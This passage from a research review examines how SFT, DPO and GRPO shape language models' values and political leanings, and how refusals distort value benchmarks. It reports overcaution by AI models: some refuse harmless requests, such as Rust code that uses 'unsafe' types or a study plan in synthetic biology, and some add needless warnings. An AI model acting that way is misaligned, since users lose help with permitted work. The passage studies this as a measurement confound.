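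They also tried different margins and found little change in the results. They take this as evidence that the form of the loss limits SimPO, but it seems to be evidence against their account. If training stopped once the model reached the margin, a larger margin should have let the model change more. The low learning rate is at least as plausible a cause of SimPO's small effect on the artificial pairs.

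### What beta does in DPO

DPO's beta also complicates the comparison. Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller beta keeps the model closer to the reference model. They varied beta and tracked the share of supportive answers on three topics, and they report that the results confirmed this. The standard derivation implies the opposite. If judges prefer one answer to another with probability $p$, the DPO loss is lowest when

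$$\Delta^{*}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a preference of 90%, the optimal shift is about 22 with a beta of 0.1 and 2.2 with a beta of 1, so a smaller beta allows a larger change.

Other papers also disagree about what a smaller beta does. *SP^2DPO* (2026), like Bhatia and colleagues, describes it as a tighter anchor to the reference model. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the standard reading, in which a smaller beta means a weaker constraint. Measurements in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) support this reading. Length-penalized runs with betas of 0.01 and 0.05 ended significantly further from the reference model than runs with a beta of 0.5, although their answers were about equally long.

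Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows how both readings can be right in different ranges. Beta sets the optimum, but it also multiplies the push at every step. If beta is tiny, the push is too weak to take the model anywhere near its distant optimum. Kruzhilov assumes that training effectively stops once the push falls below some threshold $\tau$. The shift at that point is

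$$\Delta_{\text{stop}}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right),\qquad \beta>2\tau$$

When beta is below $2\tau$, the push is under the threshold from the start and the model barely changes. The shift is largest when beta is about $4.6\tau$ and shrinks at higher betas. Kruzhilov tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and estimated $\tau$ at about 0.0006. The distance from the reference model was 0.83 per token with a beta of 0.002 and 0.54 with a beta of 0.01. At much smaller betas, the model hardly moved.

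This effect could matter for the artificial stance pairs, whose labels always favour the same side. With $p$ equal to 1, the optimal shift is infinite for every beta, so the result depends on how far training gets before it stops. But Kruzhilov's peak occurs at a beta far below the 0.1 that Bhatia and colleagues used in their main runs. The peak also appeared with plain gradient descent, and Kruzhilov notes that common optimisers such as AdamW, which adjust the step size automatically, partly hide the effect. The effect is therefore a possible but unestablished explanation for Bhatia and colleagues' finding.

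The share of supportive answers is also an imperfect measure of distance from the reference model, because training can change the wording, length and quality of answers a great deal without changing their stance. A beta sweep that tracks only stances therefore cannot show which beta keeps the model closer to the reference model overall.

### Survey answers in eleven proportions

Liu, Xu and colleagues varied both the training method and how one-sided the data were. They chose OpinionQA survey questions on which the most common answers of two groups fell on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, people with and without much higher education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They trained the models on half of the questions, with 25 rewordings of each. The share of training data with the first group's answers ranged from 0% to 100% in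 steps of 10 percentage points.

In SFT, the model imitated one group's answer to each item. In DPO, every pair contained both groups' answers, and the mixture determined how often each was preferred. In GRPO, the mixture determined how often each group's answer earned the reward. The researchers compared SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both, in either order. They used balanced data for every stage before the last, so most models had no clear leaning when the last stage began.

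The agreement score counts the questions on which the model's answer matches each group's most common answer. With $n_1$ matches for the first group and $n_2$ for the second,

$$A=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

A score of 0.5 means that the model agrees with both groups equally often. If $p$ is the first group's share of the training data, amplification is

$$\text{Amp}=\begin{cases}A-p & \text{if } p>0.5\\ p-A & \text{if } p<0.5\end{cases}$$

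If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model agrees with Democrats 85% of the time, amplification is 0.15. It is also 0.15 if 30% of the answers are Democratic and the model agrees with Democrats 15% of the time. A model that reproduces the mixture exactly has an amplification of zero.

The next table gives each model family's average on the questions covered in training. The averages include the mixtures from 10% to 90%, except the balanced one, and the highest possible value is 0.25.

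| Training path | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| SFT, DPO | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| SFT, GRPO | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Across the three families, amplification was lowest on the two paths that end with GRPO. Order also mattered, since GRPO after DPO gave much less amplification than DPO after GRPO. The model family mattered less on average but made a large difference on some paths. After SFT and GRPO, for example, Qwen almost reproduced the training mixture, while Llama and OLMo clearly exaggerated it.

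Part of this amplification arises because Liu, Xu and colleagues counted only the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. A model that learned a 70% mixture perfectly, and gave the Democratic answer a probability of 0.70 on every question, would count as agreeing with Democrats every time, for an amplification of 0.30. When they repeated the analysis with the full probabilities, amplification fell on all five paths, most after SFT, but did not disappear. They note that the ranking of the paths depends on which score they use.

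Amplification also mostly disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing. Agreement with each group then rose roughly in proportion to its share of the answers. On questions left out of training, the models still moved towards the more common group, but by less than expected from the training mixture.

It is less clear that the models learned opinions. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, most models switched towards the other group, which suggests that they had learned, at least in part, to choose particular option numbers. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect of the training mixture, though much less after SFT alone than after training paths that included DPO or GRPO. Differences between the algorithms may therefore reflect how strongly each one taught the answer format as well as an opinion.

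### Why GRPO exaggerates less

For GRPO, Liu, Xu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question and calculated an advantage for each one:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_8)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$. If all eight answers are the same, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. On a question with two options, a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 will produce eight identical answers less than 1% of the time. This rises to 66% if the model gives one option a probability of 0.95, and to 92% at 0.99.

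DPO made the models very confident even when the training data were balanced. The researchers suggest that this left GRPO with few differences to learn from, and that GRPO therefore amplifies least when it follows DPO. The KL penalty cannot be the cause, because they set its weight to zero for GRPO.

GRPO's low amplification could occur because training moved the model only part of the way towards the more common group, so it does not mean that GRPO is designed to preserve the mix of opinions. A model whose agreement stayed at 0.5 for every mixture would have an average amplification of −0.25. Partial movement from that point could leave the model close to the training mixture.

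Confidence alone also cannot explain some of the differences between model families. After SFT and GRPO on balanced data, Llama and Qwen both gave fairly uncertain answers, while OLMo was almost fully confident. Yet Llama's amplification was close to OLMo's and much higher than Qwen's.

### Removing an existing preference

Liu, Xu and colleagues also trained models that already had a political leaning. They began with eleven Llama models whose SFT data ranged from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic answers, then applied a second stage with each of the eleven mixtures. For the two most partisan starting models, the lowest shares of opposing answers that reversed the leaning were:

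| Second stage | Republican model becomes Democratic | Democratic model becomes Republican |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60% Democratic answers | 60% Republican answers |
| DPO | 80% Democratic answers | 70% Republican answers |
| GRPO | Never | Never |

Balanced data removed these leanings with SFT but not with DPO because the two loss functions differ. SFT trains the model to match how often each answer appears, so its target for balanced data is an even split wherever the model starts. DPO trains the model to change relative to the reference model. With balanced preferences, $p$ is 0.5 and the formula for the optimal shift gives zero, so the loss is already at its lowest.

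The same formula roughly predicts how much opposing data DPO needs. Suppose a Republican model gives the Democratic answer a probability of 0.001 and the Republican answer almost all the rest. To make the two equally likely, training has to raise the log odds of the Democratic answer by about 6.9. With the beta of 0.1 that Liu, Xu and colleagues used, this requires a training mixture with 67% Democratic answers. If the starting probability is 0.01, it requires 61%. In their experiment, the most Republican model reached rough balance with 70% Democratic answers.

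GRPO failed on the Republican model even when every reward went to Democratic answers, probably because the model almost never chose one. When none of its eight samples was a Democratic answer, GRPO had nothing to reinforce. The Democratic model became roughly balanced when at least 80% of the rewards went to Republican answers, but GRPO never made it lean Republican.

Adding more stages usually made a preference harder to remove. When DPO and then GRPO followed the initial SFT, no final mixture brought four of the eleven Llama starting models to equal agreement. The same was true of five starting models for Qwen and eight for OLMo. With GRPO before DPO, the numbers were three for Llama, seven for Qwen and none for OLMo, so the order that best removes a preference depends on the model family. The earlier stages in these runs repeated the starting model's mixture, so some of the difficulty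 comes from learning the same preference more than once.

### Early preferences and later stability

Two models with the same final agreement score can respond differently to pressure. Liu, Xu and colleagues tried to push each of 297 Llama models towards the opposing political group and measured the flip rate, the share of answers matching the favoured group that changed to the opposing group's answer.

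The table covers models that leaned Democratic after two training stages. The interventions include instructing the model to ignore the question and give the Republican answer, removing half of the final stage's changes to the model's parameters, and fine-tuning the model further on 40 Republican answers.

| Leaning after the first stage | Instruction to switch | Half of the last changes removed | 40 opposing examples |
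|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% | 37% |

Models that began with a clear leaning resisted the instruction better than models that began neutral, even if later training had reversed that leaning. But the reversed leaning was fragile. When the researchers removed half of the last changes to the model's parameters, the Republican answer returned in more than half of the cases. The first preference had not fully disappeared, although the agreement score did not show this.

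Qwen and OLMo showed similar patterns for most of the interventions, but the model families differed more in their susceptibility to prompts than to parameter changes. Qwen was the easiest of the three to sway with prompts. Early training may affect stability partly through confidence, because SFT on one-sided answers leaves a model much more certain than SFT on balanced answers. The groups in the table therefore differ both in which side the first stage favoured and in how certain it made them.

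Evidence from outside value research also suggests that the order of training can make a lasting difference, even when the final settings are the same. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports that two DPO training paths ending with the same beta produced measurably different results on capability tests.

### Training path or model family

The training path mattered more than the model family in this experiment, but Murthy and colleagues found the reverse for honesty and kindness. Both findings can be true because the experiments used different training data, starting models and measures.

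The survey data addressed the tested opinions directly. Every training item contained an answer from one of the two groups, and every DPO pair contrasted the two groups' answers. UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF contain mostly general requests, so they give a much weaker signal on questions such as how to tell a friend that a cake tastes bad. Strong, specific data can make different model families answer more alike. With weaker data, more of their earlier differences should remain.

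The studies also started from different kinds of models. Liu, Xu and colleagues began with base models and usually gave them balanced SFT before the final stage. This SFT removed much of any initial difference in the models' political agreement. Murthy and colleagues began with finished assistants, so the difference they found between model families could include the effects of earlier post-training.

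The amplification score also does not capture a constant difference in political leaning between families. Suppose one model agrees with Democrats 0.05 more than another at every mixture. This raises its amplification by 0.05 when most of the data are Democratic and lowers it by the same amount when most are Republican, so the two effects cancel in the average. Murthy and colleagues directly measured the weights that models gave to honesty and kindness, so a constant difference would remain in their results.

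Liu, Xu and colleagues partly tested whether the starting point matters by repeating their experiment with instruction-tuned versions of the three models. After SFT on the survey data, their agreement scores differed from the base versions' scores by only 0.02 on average. The differences were larger when training included DPO or GRPO, especially when most of the data were Republican. An assistant's earlier training seems to matter more when the next stage uses a preference or reinforcement learning method than when it uses SFT on answers to the tested questions.

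## Do value tests measure values or refusals?

Safety tuning teaches a model to decline some requests, and many value tests count a refusal as a choice between values. Two models can therefore seem to hold different values when they differ mainly in how often they refuse. Neutral answers are also ambiguous, because they may reflect either even-handedness or evasion. A base model can get a moderate score merely because its answers are incoherent and average out.

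### A test built from conflicts between values

The ranking of Olmo 3's values, in which safety rose during SFT and fell during DPO, relies on a test from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) originally built the test to find gaps and contradictions in the documents that tell models how to behave. They sampled 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in real conversations with Claude. For each pair, a language model wrote a user request that makes it hard to satisfy both values, along with versions that favour one or the other. This produced more than 410,000 usable requests. In one, written for the values "responsible creativity" and "moral instruction", the user wants an exciting story about two 14-year-old shoplifters, without any moral lesson.

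Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. A language model scored each answer on both values, using the same scale of 0 to 6 that Sun and colleagues later applied to Olmo. With $r_i^v$ as model $i$'s score on value $v$, the disagreement on a request is the larger of two standard deviations, one for each value:

$$D=\max_{v}\ \text{std}\big(r_1^{v},\ldots,r_{12}^{v}\big)$$

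The researchers kept requests with a $D$ of at least 1.5. A standard deviation can't exceed half the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so at least two models must differ by at least 3 points. A request with six models at 5 and six at 2 would just qualify. After they removed near-duplicates, 43,960 requests remained.

Selecting requests this way helps find contradictions but is a drawback in a test of values. Two models disagree sharply when one helps and the other declines, so keeping only the requests with strong disagreement probably raised the share in which the models differed because one refused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than 10% of the selected requests.

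### How a refusal scores as a value

*Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (Hua, Engels and colleagues, 2026) includes a request from a user who claims to be helping the police with a child abuse case and asks how investigators recover deleted files. The request sets "legal justice" against "experience sharing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance and recommended working with the police force's own specialists. Its answer scored 2 out of 6 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing.

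Both scores are below the midpoint of 3, so the refusal served neither value well. But Sun and colleagues' ranking method depends only on which score is higher, so legal justice would win this match. If a model declines many such requests, legal justice will rise in its ranking, whatever the reason for the refusals.

Suppose that a refusal always counts as a win for privacy over curiosity. If a model refuses a share $\rho$ of the requests and favours privacy in a share $a$ of its other answers, privacy's win rate is

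$$w=\rho+(1-\rho)\,a$$

Two invented models show how misleading this can be:

| Model | Refuses | Favours privacy when it answers | Privacy's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| B | 5% | 60% | 62% |

Model B favours privacy more often when it answers, but privacy has a higher win rate in model A. The formula also applies to a single model before and after training. If preference tuning cut model A's refusal rate from 40% to 20% and changed nothing else, privacy's win rate would fall from 70% to 60%.

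In *Where Do LLM Values Come From*, Sun and colleagues measured how closely the values in the test are tied to refusals. They gave each value a refusal score, the share of its top-scoring sample answers that are refusals. For some values, such as "intellectual property rights", the top answer is consistently a refusal, so a model can show the strongest support for the value by declining the request.

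Among the twelve models in the original study, these refusal scores had a strong positive correlation with the value rankings of the Claude models and a strong negative correlation with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The values that Claude models appear to hold most firmly are therefore largely those that a model can express by refusing, and the same values rank low in Gemini and Grok.

Using Claude 4 Opus to write the scale's sample answers may have made this worse, because Claude models refuse more than the others do. Another author might have illustrated respect for intellectual property with an answer that helps while explaining the limits of copyright. In their summary of the study, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues list two related sources of bias: the values come from Claude's conversations, and Claude models did most of the judging.

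Refusing a dangerous request does express a value under a behavioural definition, because the model puts safety first. But that doesn't justify counting one tendency to refuse as dozens of separate values. "Trauma responsiveness" and "age & developmental appropriateness" both fell during Olmo 3's DPO stage, and Sun and colleagues attribute most of the change in that stage to a lower tendency to refuse. The two drops therefore may not reflect separate changes in how the model responds to trauma and to children.

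Some refusals also serve no recognisable value. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues describe a request for Rust code that uses "unsafe" types, a standard feature of the programming language. The larger models refused, while smaller versions correctly treated the request as harmless. The refusals probably came from misreading the word "unsafe", but a value test could still record them as caution.

### Refusals and differences between families

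Claude models refused up to seven times as often as other models in the original study, usually with an explanation and an offer of other help. OpenAI's o3 was the most likely to decline without elaborating. These habits can make two families look like opposites. Hua and colleagues found that Claude's and Grok's value rankings are negatively correlated, and opposite attitudes to refusal could be enough to produce this result. If two rankings have correlations $r_1$ and $r_2$ with the refusal scores, the correlation between the rankings themselves can be no higher than

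$$r_1r_2+\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

With invented values of 0.8 for Claude and −0.8 for Grok, the upper limit is −0.64 + 0.36, or −0.28. The two rankings would be negatively correlated even if the models agreed on everything unrelated to refusal.

Hua and colleagues also tested whether a ranking of values based on 90% of the requests could predict which value a model would favor in the other 10%. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok 4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini, where guessing would give 50%. The two most predictable models also gave the most outlying answers in the original study, with Grok 4 more willing to answer requests that other models treated as harmful and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes refusing harmless ones. A firm habit of complying or refusing would make a model's choices easy to predict. But o3 reached only 62.6% despite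 its many outright refusals, so a high refusal rate does not always make a model's choices predictable.

A refusal may come from a separate safeguard rather than the model under test. Claude 4 Opus rejected far more biology requests than Claude 4 Sonnet did, including a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues attribute this mainly to the constitutional classifier, a filter that Anthropic deployed with Opus to block dangerous content. Adding or removing such a filter could change a model's apparent values without retraining it.

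Other differences between families are harder to explain by refusals. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had Claude 4 Opus name the values that set each model's answer apart, then sorted them into 26 categories. Gemini and Grok showed "emotional depth" more often, while OpenAI's models more often showed "efficiency and resource optimization". Refusals could more easily explain Claude's lead on "ethical responsibility", because a refusal with a moral explanation would naturally fall into that category.

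Hua and colleagues offer some evidence that the rankings hold beyond single answers. An automated auditor held longer conversations with four models, and the rankings predicted better than chance which of two values a model would show. In one pair, Grok 4 ranked "dramatic craft" 12th and "narrative restraint" 986th out of about 3,000. However, a tendency to refuse would also carry over into longer conversations, so this check is better evidence that the rankings are stable than that the values in them are named correctly.

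### The test without refusals

Sun and colleagues built a second version of the test to remove the problem. They changed the generation instructions so that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not refuse the requests and the sample answers would contain no refusals. Every value in the new test therefore has a refusal score of zero.

The models' new rankings still correlated with the refusal scores from the old test. Values that a model could express by refusing in the old test still rose and fell together during training, though less closely. Sun and colleagues conclude that a broader safety tendency connects these values. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may also add more warnings to harmless answers or recommend a professional more often.

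This tendency also appears inside the models. When Sun and colleagues compared the activation vectors for the values, much of the variation lay along two directions, from safe to unsafe and from emotion to logic. A test with 265 values may therefore measure far fewer independent tendencies. These directions explained less of the variation in the new test, as one would expect if refusals had made different values look more alike.

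The second test does not fully separate values from refusals, because leaving out requests that a model might refuse also removes many of the dangerous ones, where safety matters most. The weaker correlation could mean that refusals no longer distort the scores, or that the new requests give models fewer occasions to show concern for safety. A test would avoid this ambiguity if it kept the same requests and reported the refusal rate separately from the values in the remaining answers.

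### What a neutral answer means

Neutral answers are just as hard to interpret. A model that sets out both sides of the abortion debate may be following a principle of fairness, or it may have learned to answer every question as a list of arguments. A model that says it has no opinions avoids the question. Many of WildChat's neutral examples were refusals, so the large rise in neutral answers after SFT on that dataset may partly reflect models avoiding questions more often.

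The answer options can affect whether a model appears neutral. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) revisited a finding by Mazeika and others that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. They asked GPT-4o to compare 11 countries in pairs, first on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. It chose the middle every time, so every country scored 0.50. When the researchers removed the middle option, GPT-4o ranked some countries above others.

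Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences are largely a product of the question format, though the neutral option may instead hide a real lean. The five-point scale shows GPT-4o's position when it is free to treat lives as equal, which is itself a value, while the four-point scale shows how it breaks a tie when it has no neutral option. The four-point result could matter if a model had to allocate scarce medical supplies, but it is weak evidence that the model believes some lives are worth less.

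Neutrality also has no agreed definition. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore avoid the term "political bias", which implies a departure from a neutral point. They note that a voter can look moderate by having no opinions, by having mild ones, or by having strong opinions that cancel out. An average score cannot distinguish these cases, so a model whose score became more neutral during training could have lost its opinions, softened them, or acquired new ones on the other side.

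Zhang, Sleight and colleagues suggest that some questions can't be answered without favouring some value. They describe a request about whether a company should charge less in poorer regions. One OpenAI model stressed fairness and another stressed the demands of business, and the judges found that both had broken OpenAI's rule to take an objective point of view.

Consistency tests also have trouble separating values from refusals. *VAL-Bench* (2025) contains 115,000 pairs of prompts that frame a controversy from opposite sides, and it gives higher scores to models that express the same view under both framings. A model that declined both prompts would be perfectly consistent without expressing any view. The paper describes a trade-off between refusing and expressing values openly.

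### Why base models can look moderate

Most base models scored near the centre in the political comparisons, while their tuned versions scored to the left. But the base models may not be as centrist as their scores suggest. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) notes that base models often answer incoherently, which adds noise and pulls their scores towards the middle.

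Rozado measured political leanings in four ways. The first was a set of three popular political quizzes, each repeated ten times, on which base models scored close to the centre. The other three used text that the models wrote freely: how its vocabulary compared with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, its policy recommendations, and its tone towards 290 public figures. On these three, base models leaned mildly left. Tuned models leaned further left on all four.

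The three text-based measures also have weaknesses. Rozado notes that phrases Democrats favour, such as "gun violence", may be more common in everyday language than Republican ones such as "balanced budget". GPT-4o mini, which may have its own political leanings, judged the policy recommendations and the tone. The mild lean in base models is therefore less certain than the stronger one in tuned models.

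A simple calculation shows how noise can imitate moderation. Let $s$ be the score a model would get if all its answers reflected the question, on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and let $m$ be the share of its answers that are random. Random answers average zero, so the expected score is

$$(1-m)\,s$$

A model with an $s$ of −0.4 that answers at random three-quarters of the time will score −0.1. If fine-tuning only taught it to answer coherently, its score would fall to −0.4, and the training would seem to have moved it left.

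In an extreme case, the base version of Mistral Nemo always chose the first option, so Aldahoul and colleagues excluded it. Averaging its answers over both orders would have made it look perfectly moderate, although they contained no information about its politics. The Center for AI Safety also presents each pair of options in both orders when it ranks the values of newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This cancels the effect of order on the average, but researchers still have to check that the model's choices depend on the content.

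The three base models that Aldahoul and colleagues kept gave the same answer to more than 85% of the questions when the order of the options was reversed, so their central scores don't come mainly from a preference for the first option. However, a model that supported every policy would also answer consistently, and it would look moderate if the survey had similar numbers of liberal and conservative proposals. Asking about each proposal and its opposite would reveal this, because the model would support both.

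Noise may also explain an apparent conflict with Ceron and colleagues' results, in which base OLMo 3 already leaned in much the same directions as its tuned versions. Random answers make scores smaller but leave the pattern across issues intact. In this invented example, positive scores mean support, and only a tenth of the base model's answers reflect the question:

| Issue | Tuned model | Base model |
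|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Open migration policy | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Expanded welfare state | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Stricter law and order | −0.30 | −0.03 |

The base model looks neutral on every issue, but its scores correlate perfectly with the tuned model's. A study can detect this pattern only if it collects enough answers. If each answer counts as +1 or −1 and the model is almost evenly split, the standard error of the average of $n$ answers is about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With ten answers, the error is 0.32, far too large to detect a lean of 0.06. Ceron and colleagues collected 2,160 answers for each statement, which would reduce the error to about 0.02 if the answers were independent. They were not fully independent, so the actual reduction was smaller.

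This reconciles the two findings but leaves open whether the base model has a strong lean hidden by incoherent answers or a weak lean that later training strengthens. Pretraining has a larger role in the first account, and post-training in the second. Comparing answers only on questions that the base model answers consistently would help to separate the two accounts, because a hidden lean should be strong in those answers. In Aldahoul and colleagues' study, the base Qwen and Falcon models gave steady but centrist answers, which suggests a weak lean unless those models simply tended to agree with the statements they were given.

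### Do values survive rewording?

Tuned models answer more coherently, but the format of a question still affects their answers. Khan and colleagues gave five assistants, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the response scale and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

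That benchmark is lower than it sounds. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so a shift of 0.114 equals moving one step on about a third of the questions. A shift of that size is enough to undermine a claim that a model's answers are closer to those of Germans than to those of Brazilians, but it doesn't mean the answers have switched from support to opposition.

The team also had the models choose between cover letters written in contrasting cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the preferences on three of six cultural dimensions, and so did changing the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach. Tang, Pan and colleagues tested six kinds of prompt in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems* and likewise conclude that value rankings are not stable. However, their prompts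 were designed to change a model's values, so the result is better evidence of how easily a user can steer a model than of how accidental differences in wording affect it.

Results were steadier for American policy questions. Aldahoul and colleagues reworded their instruction that models answer as a voter, then measured agreement with the original answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The average was about 0.7, which means roughly 15% of answers changed for a model that supports half the policies. The researchers call the positions "essentially invariant" to the wording, which is too strong, but a change of that size would rarely turn a clearly liberal model into a conservative one.

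Refusals affect this result too. Several models declined to take a position when the prompt asked for an answer "as an LLM" instead of as a voter, so a user who asks an assistant for its own opinion may get a refusal where the test recorded a liberal view. The average kappa covers only the 33 of 43 models that took a stance on at least half the questions under every wording.

### What averaging can recover

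The usual reply to these findings is that single answers vary but their average is stable. In the 106-model study, Zhang, Chen and colleagues treat a model's values as a distribution over about 150,000 queries. A model's answers vary from one query to the next, but they cluster around a centre that differs between models. The answers of 11 of 21 representative models varied less than those of any national group in the World Values Survey. Differences in averages accounted for about 92% of the squared distance between the models and the human groups, and differences in spread accounted for the rest.

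Averaging works well against random variation but not against an effect that all the prompts share. Suppose the score on prompt $i$ is the sum of the model's underlying tendency $v$, the effect $f$ of the answer format, and random variation $e_i$. The average over $n$ prompts is

$$\bar{x}=v+f+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i$$

Increasing $n$ shrinks the last term but does not change $f$. Zhang, Chen and colleagues varied the situation in the prompt but kept the survey items and a rating scale, so even 150,000 queries cannot remove an effect of the scale. Base Mistral Nemo would also have produced a very stable profile if every prompt had listed "support" first.

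The average also depends on which situations are tested. In the same study, prompts about social norms significantly changed eight of the ten values, and prompts about hierarchy changed six. A stable profile is therefore good evidence of how a model behaves across the prompts tested, but weaker evidence that it would express the same values everywhere.

Comparisons between training stages depend on whether $f$ is the same for both checkpoints. An SFT model and the DPO model trained from it have both learned to answer as assistants, so much of the format effect should cancel when researchers subtract one score from the other. It is less likely to cancel between a base model and its SFT version, because base models are more sensitive to wording. Refusals do not cancel in either comparison, because both SFT and DPO can change how often a model refuses.

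## Can a model's values be traced to one stage?

Even a perfect test of a model's values would not show which training stage produced them. Researchers can measure how much a value changed during each stage only if the developer has released a checkpoint from every stage, and few have. Those measurements also apply only to that sequence of stages, because the effect of each stage depends on the ones before it. Developers often train a model on answers from another company's assistant, so some of the model's values may come from that assistant's training.

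### What a family name covers

Two model families usually differ in pretraining text, architecture, example answers, preference data and company policy. A difference between the values of Llama and Qwen could come from any of these.

In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 models on their reactions to advice. They collected 104 questions from chatbot users, Reddit posts and letters to the advice column Dear Abby, and had GPT-4o write five answers to each. They then asked 681 people to rate, on a six-point scale, how similar the answers were to their own thoughts, with about 46 ratings per answer. The same people filled in a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's ten basic values. An answer counts as a measure of benevolence, for example, if people who score high on benevolence tend to identify with it. The models rated the same answers on the same scale. A model's score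 for a value is its average rating of the answers linked to that value, minus its average rating of all answers.

Most of the models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction, and low on power, achievement and tradition. Han and colleagues suggest that this pattern probably comes from instruction tuning and safety training. They did not test this idea, and could not have done so with these models, because all 44 were finished assistants. Pretraining might explain the pattern equally well. Surveys usually find that people also rank benevolence near the top of their values and power near the bottom, so a model could have picked up this order from human writing.

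Scores also vary widely under a single name:

| Model | Benevolence | Self-direction | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.35 | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.84 | 0.33 | −0.55 |
| Mistral Small, September 2024 | −0.22 | −0.38 | −0.57 |
| Mistral Small, January 2025 | 0.92 | 0.60 | −0.74 |

The two releases of Mistral Small differ by 1.14 on benevolence, while GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Grok 2 and DeepSeek R1, from four different companies, all score between 0.53 and 0.79. Readers cannot tell from the scores whether Mistral AI changed the pretraining, the example answers or the preference data between its two releases.

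The spread within Llama 3.1 may partly reflect how the models use the rating scale. A model that gave every answer the same rating would score zero on every value, and the smallest Llama comes close to that. It may hold the same values as the largest one but be worse at telling the answers apart, or less likely to give strong ratings.

With enough models, statistics can separate the effects of some factors that vary together across model families. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared 77 open models on how closely their similarity judgments match people's, typically on which of two objects is more like a third. Instruction tuning was among the strongest predictors of a close match, while the number of parameters mattered little. The same method could work for values, but it would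 face two problems already present in this study. The label "instruction-tuned" covers both SFT and preference tuning. The base models also received a slightly different prompt, which ended in "Answer:", so part of their disadvantage may come from the format.

### Credit depends on the order of the stages

Suppose that 20% of a base model's answers support immigration. SFT multiplies the odds of a supportive answer by 16, and DPO multiplies them by 4, whichever comes first. The odds start at 0.25 and end at 16, so support ends at 94% in either order. The share of the change that DPO appears to cause still depends on the order:

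| Order | Base model | After first stage | After second stage | Change during DPO | DPO's share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | 20% | 80% | 94% | 14 points | 19% |
| DPO, then SFT | 20% | 50% | 94% | 30 points | 40% |

DPO does exactly the same thing to the odds in both rows. It gets less credit when it comes second because the percentage is already close to its ceiling. On a scale of log odds, DPO's share is the same in both orders:

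$$\frac{\log 4}{\log 4+\log 16}=\frac{1}{3}$$

Most studies of values report percentages or average scores. Because developers nearly always run SFT before preference tuning, these measures can understate the effect of preference tuning when both stages push in the same direction.

Real stages can also interact, and changing the scale doesn't fix that. In the survey experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues, a second round of SFT moved models towards the mix of opinions in its own data, whatever their starting point. If SFT came last in the example and ran for long enough, support would end near its share of the SFT data, and little of DPO's effect would remain. One could average DPO's contribution over both orders, which game theorists call its Shapley value. This gives 22 points in the example above, but the average gives half its weight to an order that developers hardly ever use.

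Assigning each training stage a share of a change in values stops making sense when one stage partly reverses another. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models at the base stage, after SFT, and after later training with DPO, RLHF or GRPO. Copies of each checkpoint played one another for 200 rounds in games where players can cooperate or act in their own interest. In most of the games, models cooperated less when they could see the last forty rounds instead of the last two. The drop averaged about 1 percentage point for the base models, 8 after SFT and 11 after the later stage. Both stages increased the average drop, so SFT accounts for roughly 7 of the 10 points that post-training added.

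One of the games, Assurance, offers each player a choice between a sure payoff and a larger one that depends on enough others joining a project. With forty visible rounds and the highest reward for joining, average cooperation fell from 87.2% to 80.8% during SFT, then rose to 85.2% in the later stage. As shares of the net change of −2 points, SFT would account for 320% and the later stage for −220%. The changes are clearer in points, as a fall of 6.4 followed by a rise of 4.4.

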